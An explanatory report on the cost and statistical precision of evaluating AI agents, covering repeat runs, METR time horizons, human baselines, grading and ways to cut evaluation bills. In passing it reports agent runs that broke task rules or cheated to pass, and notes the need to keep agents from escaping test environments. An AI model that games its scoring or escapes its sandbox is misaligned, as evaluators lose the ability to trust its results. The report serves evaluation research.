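Giving both models the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of the difference between two models' scores into the same two parts as the variance of a single score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models can complete. For two models with that correlation and the variances from the GPT-5 example, detecting a 10-point difference with one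 run per task would take about 390 tasks for each model if the tasks were different, but only about 200 if both models attempted the same ones.

Repeats also help more in such a comparison. Six runs of each shared task shrink the standard error of the difference by 32%, twice as much as for a single score. The evaluator would then need only 92 tasks, though the total would rise from 200 to about 550 runs per model. Even with unlimited repeats of 500 shared tasks, the evaluator couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about 4 points on similar tasks.

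A comparison on a single task also needs many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, testing six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Scores from identical runs typically varied by 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker combination scored higher 28 to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

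Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. An evaluator who makes more runs and reports the best one will encounter more of these violations, so someone has to check the top results before accepting them.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates what it costs a company to check whether an update has made its agent worse. Detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so testing 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run costs $25,000 to $75,000. Stopping as soon as the answer is clear can lower the cost. But 100 runs are enough only if the agent usually succeeds and the company already knows its earlier success rate. If the rate fell from 50% to 40% and the company had to test both versions, the standard formula gives about 420 runs of each.

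### The chance that every run succeeds

An average of 50% could mean that an agent always solves half the tasks or that it solves every task half the time. Evaluators distinguish these cases with two measures. pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs of a task, then for that task

> pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

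where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. The score for the suite is the average over its tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Simply raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, which is too high on average because it treats the observed 80% as the exact success rate.

DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%, so the agent's results depend heavily on the task. On a customer-service test that Hugging Face cites, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed.

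For misuse, pass@*k* is usually the relevant measure, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. pass^*k* matters more when an agent must work unsupervised and one failure would stop it, or when a company depends on the agent. Measuring pass^*k* takes at least *k* runs of every task. Very high reliability is as expensive to prove as very low ability. For example, showing that an agent succeeds on a task at least 99% of the time takes 299 successes in a row. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, and said they had too few tasks to measure horizons for 95% success confidently.

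### METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR calculates its intervals by resampling. In the method Kwa and colleagues describe, a program randomly draws groups of related tasks from the real data, then tasks within those groups, then runs within those tasks. The same group can be drawn more than once. The program does this 10,000 times and calculates a time horizon from each resampled data set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

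The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. More runs of the same tasks would barely narrow the interval. METR needs harder tasks, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

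The trend across models is more certain than any single estimate. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues estimate that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Because models tested on the same suite share these errors, two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly. But the shared errors cancel only while the suite has tasks hard enough for both models.

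### What evaluators do, and what official guidance recommends

Many published scores still come without error bars. Wang and colleagues give none for OSWorld-Pro, where six models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%. If each score comes from one run of each of the 305 tasks, its standard error as an estimate of performance on similar tasks is about 2.5 points, which is too large to rank the six models reliably. Running all 14 models once costs about $12,800 in tokens, so running them eight times would cost about $102,000, plus grading.

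Hugging Face says most of the evaluation costs it collected were for single runs. It estimates that eight repeats would raise the cost of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and of a PaperBench evaluation of one agent from $9,500 to more than $75,000. For the leaderboard's exact tasks, the extra $280,000 would narrow the confidence intervals by 65%. For similar tasks, it would narrow them by only about 16% if the leaderboard's tasks resemble METR's. It would also make pass^8 measurable. The extra runs are therefore worth buying to measure reliability, but not just to get a more precise average. By April 2026 the Princeton project had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

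Official guidance advises evaluators to consider repeated runs but doesn't specify how many. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting tests of models and agents. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US and the UK, builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, balance the number of trials against the budget, use a power calculation to choose the number of items, and report uncertainty. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. It formally excludes agentic tests, where each repeat costs most, although the network says many of its recommendations apply to them too.

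NIST and AISI also recommend statistical models that get more information from the same runs. The one described in the guide that NIST announced in February estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 AI models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required extra assumptions. It also separates variation between repeated runs of the same question from variation between questions. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more between questions. Money for more trials would therefore be better spent on repeats for the other set.

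UK AISI's *HiBayES* describes similar software for small data sets in which runs are grouped by task and tasks by subject area. AISI built it partly because solving a single agentic task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, which forces evaluators to work with few results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the method with three simpler ones. Methods that ignored the grouping could produce false differences between models. Resampling whole groups, as METR does, avoided that problem, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agentic test, the HiBayES estimate of how much extra reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The comparison comes from HiBayES's developers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

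## What do engineering and human work add?

Every extra run takes staff time as well as tokens, because someone has to launch it, restart it if it breaks and check the result. Labor also goes into writing tasks, timing people on them and grading answers. All this work can cost more than the model use, and evaluators have to repeat much of it when a test becomes too easy for newer models.

### Testing one model at METR

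To measure a model's time horizon, METR staff first get the model working on METR's systems. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and debug an interface they haven't used before. For an open-weight model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and stores no data, because METR keeps its tasks private. They then adjust the scaffold on a separate practice set, since tuning it on the scored tasks could inflate the score.

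The rest of the routine, from the roughly 1,000 runs to the final review, brings the total to at least one to two weeks. Staff restart runs that break, then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people look for more by hand, and reviewers correct the scores before the final analysis.

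METR gives a duration but no head count, so estimating person-weeks requires assumptions. Suppose the checks flag 50 to 150 of the 1,000 runs and two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every flagged run. The other rows are guesses at how many working days each step takes.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Access and debugging | 1 day | 4 days |
| Choosing and adjusting the scaffold | 3 days | 8 days |
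| Launching, restarting and repairing | 2 days | 10 days |
| Reviewing flagged runs | 4 days | 13 days |
| Analysis and publication | 2 days | 5 days |
| Total | 12 days | 40 days |

That is 2.4 to 8 person-weeks, or two to four people working full time for one to two weeks. At $120 an hour, the engineers' wage in the comparison with METR's cost data, the work costs $11,500 to $38,400. A thousand runs would cost $1,840 in tokens at the Princeton project's average, and about $10,000 at AISI's average for runs allowed 50 million tokens each. So staff time is probably the larger expense unless runs cost well over $10 each. More runs also take more time to review, so repeating runs to narrow an error bar adds labour too.

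Evaluators may not get two weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some now have only days with a model before its release, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. To fit its routine into a few days, METR would need more reviewers working in parallel or would have to leave some checks until after the release. METR says its capacity is limited and that it may skip some models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

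The software that runs the tests also needs work. METR (2026) switched in January from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to AISI's open-source Inspect, and had to check that the switch didn't change the results. It compared five models on the old tasks under both platforms. At six runs per task, that comes to 5,100 runs on Inspect alone. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. Evaluators also have to keep agents from escaping the test environment. In October 2026, AISI described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

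### Writing the tasks

Few evaluators publish the hours they spend creating tasks. *AgentSynth* (2025) collected figures for some older tests. TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, took 3,000 person-hours to create, or about 17 hours per task. OSWorld, which has desktop tasks of at most 15 steps, took about 4.4 hours per task.

*AgentSynth* priced this labour at $2 to $25 an hour, which is too low for specialists who write tests of programming or cybersecurity. At $50 an hour, TheAgentCompany would have cost $150,000, or about $860 per task, and at $120 an hour, $360,000. In *AgentSynth*'s own method, models generate the tasks for about 60 cents each. This removes most of the writing, but for a risk assessment someone still has to confirm that each task is solvable and that success on it would be informative.

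In AXRP's podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said creating tasks was then the most expensive and difficult part of the work, ahead of paying people to attempt them. METR can write a task from scratch or adapt a piece of real work. Adapting gives more confidence that the task resembles what people actually do, but staff still have to fit it into the test software.

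### Paying people to attempt them

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times it is based on. METR's contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. For HCAST, METR's main collection of tasks, they worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues got 286 usable times from about 460 attempts, or one for about every 1.6 attempts. The rest failed, had a problem such as the use of forbidden AI tools, or were attempts at tasks outside the study. The ratio includes these attempts at other tasks, although they weren't wasted.

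Rein estimated from memory that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands. If the total was between $50,000 and $200,000, each attempt cost $110 to $430 on average. Lee says METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, those amounts would cover about two to nine hours per attempt. An average of nine hours is implausible because the suite includes much shorter tasks, so either the total was nearer the lower end or METR paid well above its minimum.

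The cost of an attempt is proportional to the task's length, because each attempt at a 40-hour task takes 40 paid hours. The table assumes $50 an hour, two usable times per task and 1.6 attempts per usable time. It excludes bonuses and the staff time for reviewing recordings.

| Task length | One attempt | Two usable times | Ten such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $100 | $320 | $3,200 |
| 8 hours | $400 | $1,280 | $12,800 |
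| 40 hours | $2,000 | $6,400 | $64,000 |
| 80 hours | $4,000 | $12,800 | $128,000 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | $25,600 | $256,000 |

Lee suggests that METR would ideally add tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. Human baselines for ten of each would cost $448,000, which is probably more than METR paid for all of HCAST. The actual cost could be higher, since people may fail or give up more often on longer tasks.

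Human attempts also cost far more than agent runs. Judging from METR's run records, a successful agent run on a task near the model's horizon seems to cost 3% of an engineer's wages for the same task. At that ratio, a run on a 40-hour task would cost about $144. One human attempt, paid at METR's minimum rate, would cost nearly 14 times as much.

Including the human baselines also changes how many repeat runs are worth paying for. A two-hour task would cost about $1,180, with $860 for writing it and $320 for two human baseline times. If each run costs $10, Zhou and colleagues' fixed-budget formula then recommends about eight runs per task in the GPT-5 example.

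For long tasks, people's availability may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for work that lasts weeks, because they would have to quit their jobs. Someone who could spare ten hours a week would need 16 weeks for a 160-hour task. On METR's data since 2024, models' time horizons double in about 13 weeks, so they would have more than doubled before the first result arrived.

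METR has mostly used estimated human completion times for its longest tasks instead. Of the 31 tasks in its current suite that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. Collecting two usable measurements for each of the other 26 would cost at least $33,000 on the assumptions above. Without these measurements, METR's estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on people's guesses about how long a task would take.

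A cheaper approach is to let the human participants use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. At $50 an hour, the two attempts cost about $400 per task. On most tasks, the tested agent scored below the better of the two people. This comparison shows what a person adds to a model, but not how long the task would take a person without AI, which is needed to calculate a time horizon.

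Short studies are cheap by comparison. *CentaurEval* (2025), a test of how much people contribute when they program with an AI agent, paid 45 experts about $40 each, or about $1,800 in total, and spent another $480 on their AI subscriptions.

### Simulated networks and purchased flaws

Some tests need a whole environment rather than a list of tasks. After a model completed an earlier test, The Last Ones, in April 2026, the AI Security Institute built a series of harder simulated networks, consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on their design. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts took five months to build the hardest, Zero Energy.

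The size of the team isn't public. If three to six people worked full time on the network, it would have taken 15 to 30 person-months. At 160 hours a month and $120 an hour, that would be $288,000 to $576,000, at least 40 times what the successful runs cost in tokens. AISI has reported results for three models on the network, so construction would come to $96,000 to $192,000 per model so far. UK government salaries may be lower than this rate implies, but even at half the rate, construction would cost far more than the runs.

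An evaluator can also buy an environment. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises large simulated networks to AI developers and government evaluators. Buying a network saves the time needed to build one, though the evaluator still has to connect it to its own software and check that the scoring works.

Other test material is expensive because criminals and governments want it too. An AI company asked EquiStamp, a paid testing firm, to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the firm would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about these flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. One flaw would cost more than the high estimate for all of METR's staff time on one model, and 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

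A purchased flaw may not stay useful for long either. Once anyone publishes it, a model can find it online or learn about it in training, and the task no longer measures the same ability. Publication comes sooner if the evaluator reports the flaw so that the software's maker can fix it. One AI company told Canal that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase, but each model would face a different test, and searching real systems carries its own risks.

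### Why the cost comes back

The cost of building a test matters because current models outgrow tests in much less than ten years. METR's first time-horizon results, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks. By January 2026, METR had removed 15 of these and revised 53, together two fifths of the original set, often because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. It had also added 73 tasks, which brought the total to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer.

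The larger suite was useful for measuring the best models for only a short time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called it nearly saturated and said that METR needed longer tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which is why METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. Most of the 73 added tasks already existed in HCAST and only had to pass quality checks, but tasks of 40 hours or more will need much more work.

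Changing a suite also means running old models again. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks. At six runs per task, that is about 19,000 runs, which would cost about $35,000 at the Princeton project's average price per run. Old and new results would not have been comparable without these runs, because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR didn't re-estimate another 19 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others needed a different scaffold.

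The same thing happened to AISI's networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one model completed all the earlier ones. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" than it did.

This is hard to avoid because of how long a network takes to build. In February 2026 AISI estimated that models' time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that pace. A network that takes five months to build will therefore be used to test models with at least twice the time horizon of those available when it was designed. Zero Energy can still show whether a weaker or cheaper model has caught up, but it can no longer measure how much more the best models can do.

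Lee expects tasks of up to 160 hours to extend the life of METR's suite by at least a couple of years, assuming horizons double every six or seven months. At the doubling time METR has measured since 2024, about 89 days, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in 11 months. The $448,000 in baselines would then come to roughly $41,000 per month of use, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

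### Grading work that no program can score

METR chooses tasks that a program can score, which keeps grading cheap even when the program needs hardware. *Video2World* (2026) has coding agents build simulated worlds from videos, and a program scores each world by running it on a graphics chip. Running nine setups on 222 cases cost about $9,700 in model use, and grading took 286 chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour, grading adds about $570, or 6%.

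A written answer with no fixed key has to be read to be graded, and *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the cost of having models do the reading. In the study, 16 models each researched 100 questions on the web, once per question. For every answer, another model turned the question into a checklist, split the answer into separate claims or entries, and compared each with the web pages the answer cited. Two models then searched the record of the run for the source of the wrong entries, and one of them settled disagreements.

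The 1,600 runs cost about $1,812 and the grading $1,131, or 38% of the total. The grading cost consisted of $677 for scoring the answers and $454 for tracing the errors. These figures assume list prices and no caching. Liu and colleagues had records of the graders' token use, but they had to reconstruct the agents' and chose a high estimate. More than a quarter of the graders' responses were attempts to repair badly formatted output, so better engineering could have reduced the grading cost.

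To test the graders, a person checked 946 entries from 200 answers and agreed with the model on 94.5% of them. A second person rechecked 172 entries and agreed with the first on 93.0%. On this task, the model agreed with the first reviewer about as often as the second reviewer did.

Error tracing is harder to trust. The models flagged 349 of the 2,642 steps in a sample, while the human reviewer found no step with an explicit error. Liu and colleagues explain that the models and the reviewer defined errors differently, since the models also flagged steps in which the agent merely looked at an unsuitable source. An evaluator who only needs a score could skip error tracing and cut the grading cost by 40%.

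The grader wrote a new checklist for every run, even when 16 models had answered the same question, and this flaw affects comparisons between models. All 16 checklists had the same number of strict requirements for only one of the 100 questions. Writing one checklist per question would be fairer and cheaper.

Human grading would have cost far more than using a model. The answers contained 7,685 entries. If checking each one takes ten minutes, a person would need about 1,280 hours, which at $50 an hour comes to $64,000, or 95 times the cost of scoring with the model. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) estimates a much larger gap for short conversations. Having two people each grade 108 chats would cost $1,080, at 15 minutes per chat and $20 an hour, while models could play the users and grade the chats for 17 cents. The gap is smaller in *LongSearchEval* because the grader has to read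 web pages and check many separate entries.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of agents on long desktop tasks, is close to *LongSearchEval* in cost. A set of 184 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 cost about $260, and grading them with a model cost about $120. The project also paid ten people $100 each per batch to label failures by hand.

| Test | Grader | Model use per run | Grading per run |
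|---|---|---|---|
| *Video2World* | Program on a graphics chip | $4.85 | about $0.29 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Model | $1.41 | $0.65 |
| *LongSearchEval* | Models | $1.13 | $0.71 |

People still have to check that a model grader's grades are right. The *LongSearchEval* bill leaves out labour. At ten minutes per entry and $50 an hour, the two reviewers' 1,118 checks would have cost about $9,300, more than three times the whole bill for running and grading the models. Even at five minutes per entry, they would have exceeded that bill. An evaluator can reuse such checks for later models, but has to repeat at least some of them after changing the grader or moving to a different kind of task.

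## How far can the bill be cut without losing the answer?

An evaluator can cut the bill by running fewer tasks, repeating them less, ending runs sooner or paying less per token. Paying less per token doesn't change the evidence. The other methods reduce the amount of evidence, so they are safe only if the missing evidence would not have changed the answer.

### Fewer tasks

The largest savings came early, on question-and-answer tests. In 2022, Stanford's HELM tested 30 models on 42 sets of questions for roughly $100,000. According to Hugging Face, researchers showed a year later that a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the computation gave nearly the same ranking. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computation, then uses more only on the leading ones. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, an exam of 14,000 questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. With 100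 questions drawn at random, the estimate of a 70% score would typically be off by nearly 4 points. tinyBenchmarks did better by using other models' past answers to pick questions that represent many others.

Agent tests shrink far less. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. That is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 5%, so one task solved half the time helps rank agents about as much as five tasks solved 5% of the time. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks. For the six with cost records, the median costs per pass add up to about $720 before filtering and $280 after. Hugging Face puts the reduction at 2 to 3.5 times.

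Benchmark size explains much of the difference. Cutting 99% of a 14,000-question exam leaves 140 questions, but the same cut to a 50-task suite leaves less than one task. Ndzomga's filter left 15 to 95 tasks per benchmark, so a ranking seems to need a similar number of items on exams and agent suites, and agent suites start closer to that number. Agent tasks also overlap less. In the benchmarks Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between results on two tasks was 0.03 to 0.30.

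A subset of tasks can rank agents well without predicting their scores accurately. When agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best subsets still put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order. But their predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores between agents, down from 90% when the scaffold was familiar. On one benchmark, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

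A company choosing between products may need only to know how the models rank, but an evaluator checking for a dangerous ability needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. The top-ranked model may be below that threshold, or the bottom-ranked one above it. The filter is particularly unsuitable for this check because it drops tasks that no earlier agent could solve, and a new ability would show first on those tasks. No model had succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network until GPT-6 Astra, so the filter would have removed it just before it became informative. Ndzomga advises against using the method to make claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after any large jump in performance.

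The filter also needs full results from 5 to 10 agents to start, and from about 15 to make stable choices. If an evaluator runs ten models in full and the suite stays useful for only five more, cutting 58% of the tasks for those five saves 19% of the total. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin et al., 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and found no reduction ratio that is safe in all cases. Subsets chosen from older models' answers may fail on stronger models, in which case random sampling can do about as well.

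Even deciding which of two agents is better can take most of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished tests as if they had stopped early. A partial run was enough if it contradicted the full result at most 5% of the time, included a fair share of each group of tasks, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks and the customer-service test tau-bench needed 25%, but the software test SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite fell short even at 95% because too many comparisons stayed undecided, but 75% was enough when the required share of each group was one task smaller. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, propose a rule that can return "needs more evidence" instead of a verdict.

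An evaluator could skip whole benchmarks and predict their scores from others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tried this on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release plus a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of the improvement is automatic, because known scores count as having no error. An error of 4.8 points may be acceptable for deciding which tests to run first, but it is larger than many gaps between leading models.

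### Fewer runs

A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

> chance of this result at 80% / chance of this result at 90%

A success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. The company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. It therefore concludes that the agent has got worse if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, and that it hasn't if the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Five straight failures or 20 straight successes at the start would end the test.

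A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 for the same error rates. The sequential test's average depends on the agent's true success rate:

| True success rate | Average runs before stopping |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 21 |
| 90% | about 54 |
| 85% | about 80 |
| 80% | about 54 |
| 50% | about 10 |

At $10 per run, the company would spend about $540 instead of $1,000 if the true rate were 80% or 90%. The savings are smallest when the true rate is between 80% and 90%, and a test can by chance take more than 100 runs. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* uses the same example and gives an average of 34 runs for an agent that has dropped to 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54.

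The company has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If it kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as the result looked clear, each extra check would be another chance to reach a wrong conclusion by luck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends Bayesian methods, whose conclusions don't depend on why testing stopped. These methods still require tasks in random order and a model that doesn't change during the test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can vary between repeats of the test, which makes results harder to reproduce.

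For a dangerous task, the natural rule is to stop at the first verified success. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 runs at $168 each, enough to show that the success rate is below 5% if all of them fail. A model that succeeds half the time would end the test after two runs on average, which would cost $336 instead of $9,912. A model that can't do the task would need all 59 runs, so stopping early saves nothing when the evaluator wants to show that a model is safe.

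*AgentAssay* claims to make testing 5 to 20 times cheaper with the same statistical guarantees. Its method uses sequential testing and adjusts the number of runs to how variable the agent is. It also compares the pattern of an agent's actions, such as which tools it used, before and after an update, because a full record holds more information than a pass or fail. For checks that need no new runs, it reuses old records.

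These savings depend on the company having a baseline for an agent it already knows. Bhardwaj's evidence comes from 7,605 trials of five models in three business scenarios, at a total cost of $227, or about 3 cents per trial. A change in an agent's pattern of actions also doesn't show whether the agent has become more capable. The approach could help a developer compare successive versions of one model, but an outside evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no baseline or old records.

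Splitting a long task into stages can save much more, if its assumptions hold. The evaluator sets up the situation at the start of each stage and lets the agent try that stage alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, an evaluator can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 single-stage attempts is at most 1%, provided every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task. Showing this with runs of the whole task would take about 61,000 failures and no successes, instead of 40 failures at single stages.

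If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 results cover only ten attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal and does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points. Evaluators can't check either assumption with the test itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also leave out the cost of preparing those starting points.

An evaluator can forecast how often a model would succeed with many more attempts, rather than prove a limit. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a curve to the success rates of all the tasks in a suite and use it to calculate pass@*k* for large *k*. They also give the hardest tasks more of the runs. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real samples per problem.

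The forecast is least reliable for tasks with no successes so far. A model would probably fail all ten attempts at a task whether its true success rate was 1% or 0.1%, but over 100 attempts its chance of at least one success would be 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower. The forecast for such tasks depends mostly on the assumed curve. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

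### Shorter runs

An agent's record often shows how a run will end well before it does. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained two small classifiers on other agents' runs, one to recognise coming success and one to recognise coming failure. When either is confident enough, the software stops the run and enters the predicted result as the score. They tested the method on three benchmarks with more than 21,000 recorded runs, always on an agent that the classifiers had not seen. On SWE-bench Verified, the required confidence controlled the trade-off:

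| Confidence required | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 43% | 55% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

At the settings Shi and colleagues recommend, the method saved 13 to 26% of steps and up to 44% of input tokens across the three benchmarks. The saving in input tokens is larger because the last steps re-read the longest record.

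The errors tend to fall on the strongest agents. On the command-line test TerminalBench, about one in ten of the runs that were stopped as failures would have succeeded, and one agent using Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points. Strong agents probably recover from situations where the weaker agents in the training data stayed stuck. A 2-point loss matters little for a model that succeeds half the time, but it could remove every success of a model that succeeds 2% of the time. An evaluator could guard against this by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs finish and counting how many succeed.

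Repetition is a simpler sign that a run may be worth stopping early. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, some agents repeated an identical action many times, in one case 877 times in a row. As these repetitions got longer, the success rate with the Claude Code scaffold fell from 41.9% to 3.2%. The pattern was consistent in only three of the five main scaffolds, and stopping even the most repetitive Claude Code runs could lose some successes. McFadyen and colleagues used a narrower rule in their tests with unlimited resubmission, ending a run when a second model classified at least three consecutive answers as having the same meaning.

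A fixed limit on steps needs no prediction, but it works only if late successes are rare. *DeskCraft* (2026) let the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 take up to 300 steps on desktop tasks. The model completed 17.0% of the tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181, and it completed no more after step 200. A limit of 100 steps would have kept 96% of the successes, but the evaluator could learn this only by letting the model run past 100 steps.

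For risk assessments, it is safer to screen with a low token limit, then raise it for unsolved tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each, and 60 tasks are each solved by at least one run within 10 million tokens. The evaluator then resumes the runs on the other 40 tasks with a limit of 50 million. Total use can reach 13 billion tokens, compared with 25 billion if every run had a 50-million-token limit. The real saving is smaller because successful runs stop early. The evaluator also doesn't learn how reliably the model would solve the first 60 tasks with more tokens.

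A run can also be short and cheap because the model refused the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) stopped each run as soon as the model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 runs on a cybersecurity test, so all 117 cost only $1.55. Its 9.4% success rate therefore reflects the model's safeguards more than its ability.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

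The largest saving would come from using runs of a few million tokens to predict what a model can do with 50 million. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods to do it.

Success rates often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, so the simplest forecast extends that line, but doing so magnifies small errors. If a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 16% at 8 million, the line reaches about 30% at 50 million. A 3-point error in one of the two scores moves that forecast by 4 to 7 points. The line may also flatten. *When Agents Slow Down* found that agents' gains per tenfold increase in tokens shrank at the largest budgets, and that this began at different points on different benchmarks, so extending the early trend would usually overestimate the success rate.

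Replaying long runs at lower limits avoids the problem, but the evaluator has to pay for the long runs first. When Kassianik and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the success rate was 86.4% at the full limit of $2.10 per run and 76.1% at 80 cents. Spending beyond 80 cents per run made up 38% of the total. The agent didn't know its budget, so a real limit of 80 cents would probably not have changed its behaviour.

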